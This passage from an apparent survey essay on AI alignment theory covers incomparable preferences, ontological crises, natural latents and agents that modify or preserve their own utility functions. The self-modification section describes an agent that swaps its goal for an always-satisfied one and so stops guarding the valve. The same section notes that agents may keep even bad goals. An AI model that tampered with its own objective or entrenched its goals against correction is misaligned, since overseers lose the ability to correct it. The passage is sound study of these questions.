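The axiom that people can compare any two options is also doubtful. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that an AI system trained on such a person's choices can't tell whether the person considers the options equal, is unsure which is better, or has values with no common scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that the axiom was questionable. They noted that without it utility would need several numbers instead of one, which they thought more complicated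 and less satisfactory.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as what makes a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that such standards can also conflict, with no common scale for comparing them. Someone has to decide on the content of the standards whether or not they conflict in this way.

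### Questions that arise for any goal

A better defence of leaving content out is that users can supply it themselves, as the telephone company's subscribers supplied the meaning of their messages. If researchers could guarantee that an AI system keeps whatever goal its owner gives it, the owner could supply the content. Researchers can study how to guarantee this without deciding which goals are good.

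In the diamond problem from *MIRI's Approach*, a system has to keep its goal after its model of matter changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a method that applies to any utility function. The system looks for a function that maps each state in its new model to a state in the old one, then gives the new state the old state's utility. For example, its old model of a valve might have the states "open" and "closed", and the new model might add whether the water is warm or cold. The function ignores the temperature, so both closed states keep the utility of "closed".

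The system has to find this function by comparing how the two models behave and what they predict it will observe, without using the names of the states. This can fail when people care about something the system never observes. If a distant stranger's happiness and misery lead to the same observations and respond the same way to every action, two functions fit equally well, and one of them swaps happiness and misery.

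Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a concept must carry over from one agent to another. If two agents make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, these conditions guarantee that one agent's variable is a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and each part alone must be enough to work it out.

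The error rate of a noisy line is an example. An engineer can estimate it from either of two long recordings, and someone who already knows the rate learns nothing about one recording from the other. Any agent that predicts the line equally well must therefore have variables that determine the error rate, whatever it calls them. Estimates from finite recordings are slightly off, but the theorems tolerate small errors. A goal stated in terms of the error rate could still apply after a change of model. It is not known whether "kindness" meets the same conditions.

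A system might also change its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares agents that judge the future in different ways. Suppose a system wants a building to stay dry, and succeeds 89% of the time. It could replace its utility function with one that is always 1, but it would then stop guarding the valve, and the building would stay dry only half the time. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at that point expects a utility of 1 with the change and 0.89 without it, so it makes the change. An agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its present utility function expects only 0.5 with the change, so it refuses. The same argument holds for any goal that the change would harm.

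*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also finds that under certain conditions a system will choose to keep its utility function. This protects bad goals as well as good ones, and the book treats a badly chosen function as the bigger risk. Human values change, and few people today would want machines to enforce the prejudices of past centuries. The book's proposed system therefore redefines its utility function at intervals, whether or not the change scores well under its current function.

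Other researchers look for structure that all values share. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes a rule, based on cause and effect, for when values are independent of one another. Vassend then uses the rule to apply results from the study of causation to values. Like the work on changing models, this could be useful to people who disagree completely about what is good.

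### Values and the six conditions

Kelly's gambler meets all six conditions, but keeping a goal intact meets only some of them:

| Condition | Growing a reinvested resource | Keeping a given goal |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed task | Yes | Yes, but success is hard to check |
| A part that can be dropped | Yes, what the money is for | Yes, if the owner can supply the goal |
| Probabilities that can be estimated | Yes, by counting wrong tips | In small models |
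| A limit on all designs | Mutual information | None known |
| Designs that approach the limit | Yes, at fair odds | No limit to approach |
| Working systems to test on | Betting and financial markets | Current AI models |

Leaving out content works much less well for deciding which goals are good, because people don't agree on the task and the content is what they need to decide.

Wentworth and Lorell come closest to filling the gap in the right-hand column. Their theorems give conditions under which translation must succeed, but they don't provide a way to measure how much of a goal the best possible design could preserve. Without such a measure, a designer whose system has lost part of its goal can't tell whether a better design would have kept that part.

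Checking success is a more basic difficulty. Telephone engineers could compare the words received with the words spoken, but nobody has a complete written copy of a person's values to compare with an AI system's goal, and the person's choices are an unreliable substitute. If the system's owner can't write the goal down correctly, a perfect method of preserving goals would preserve the owner's mistakes.
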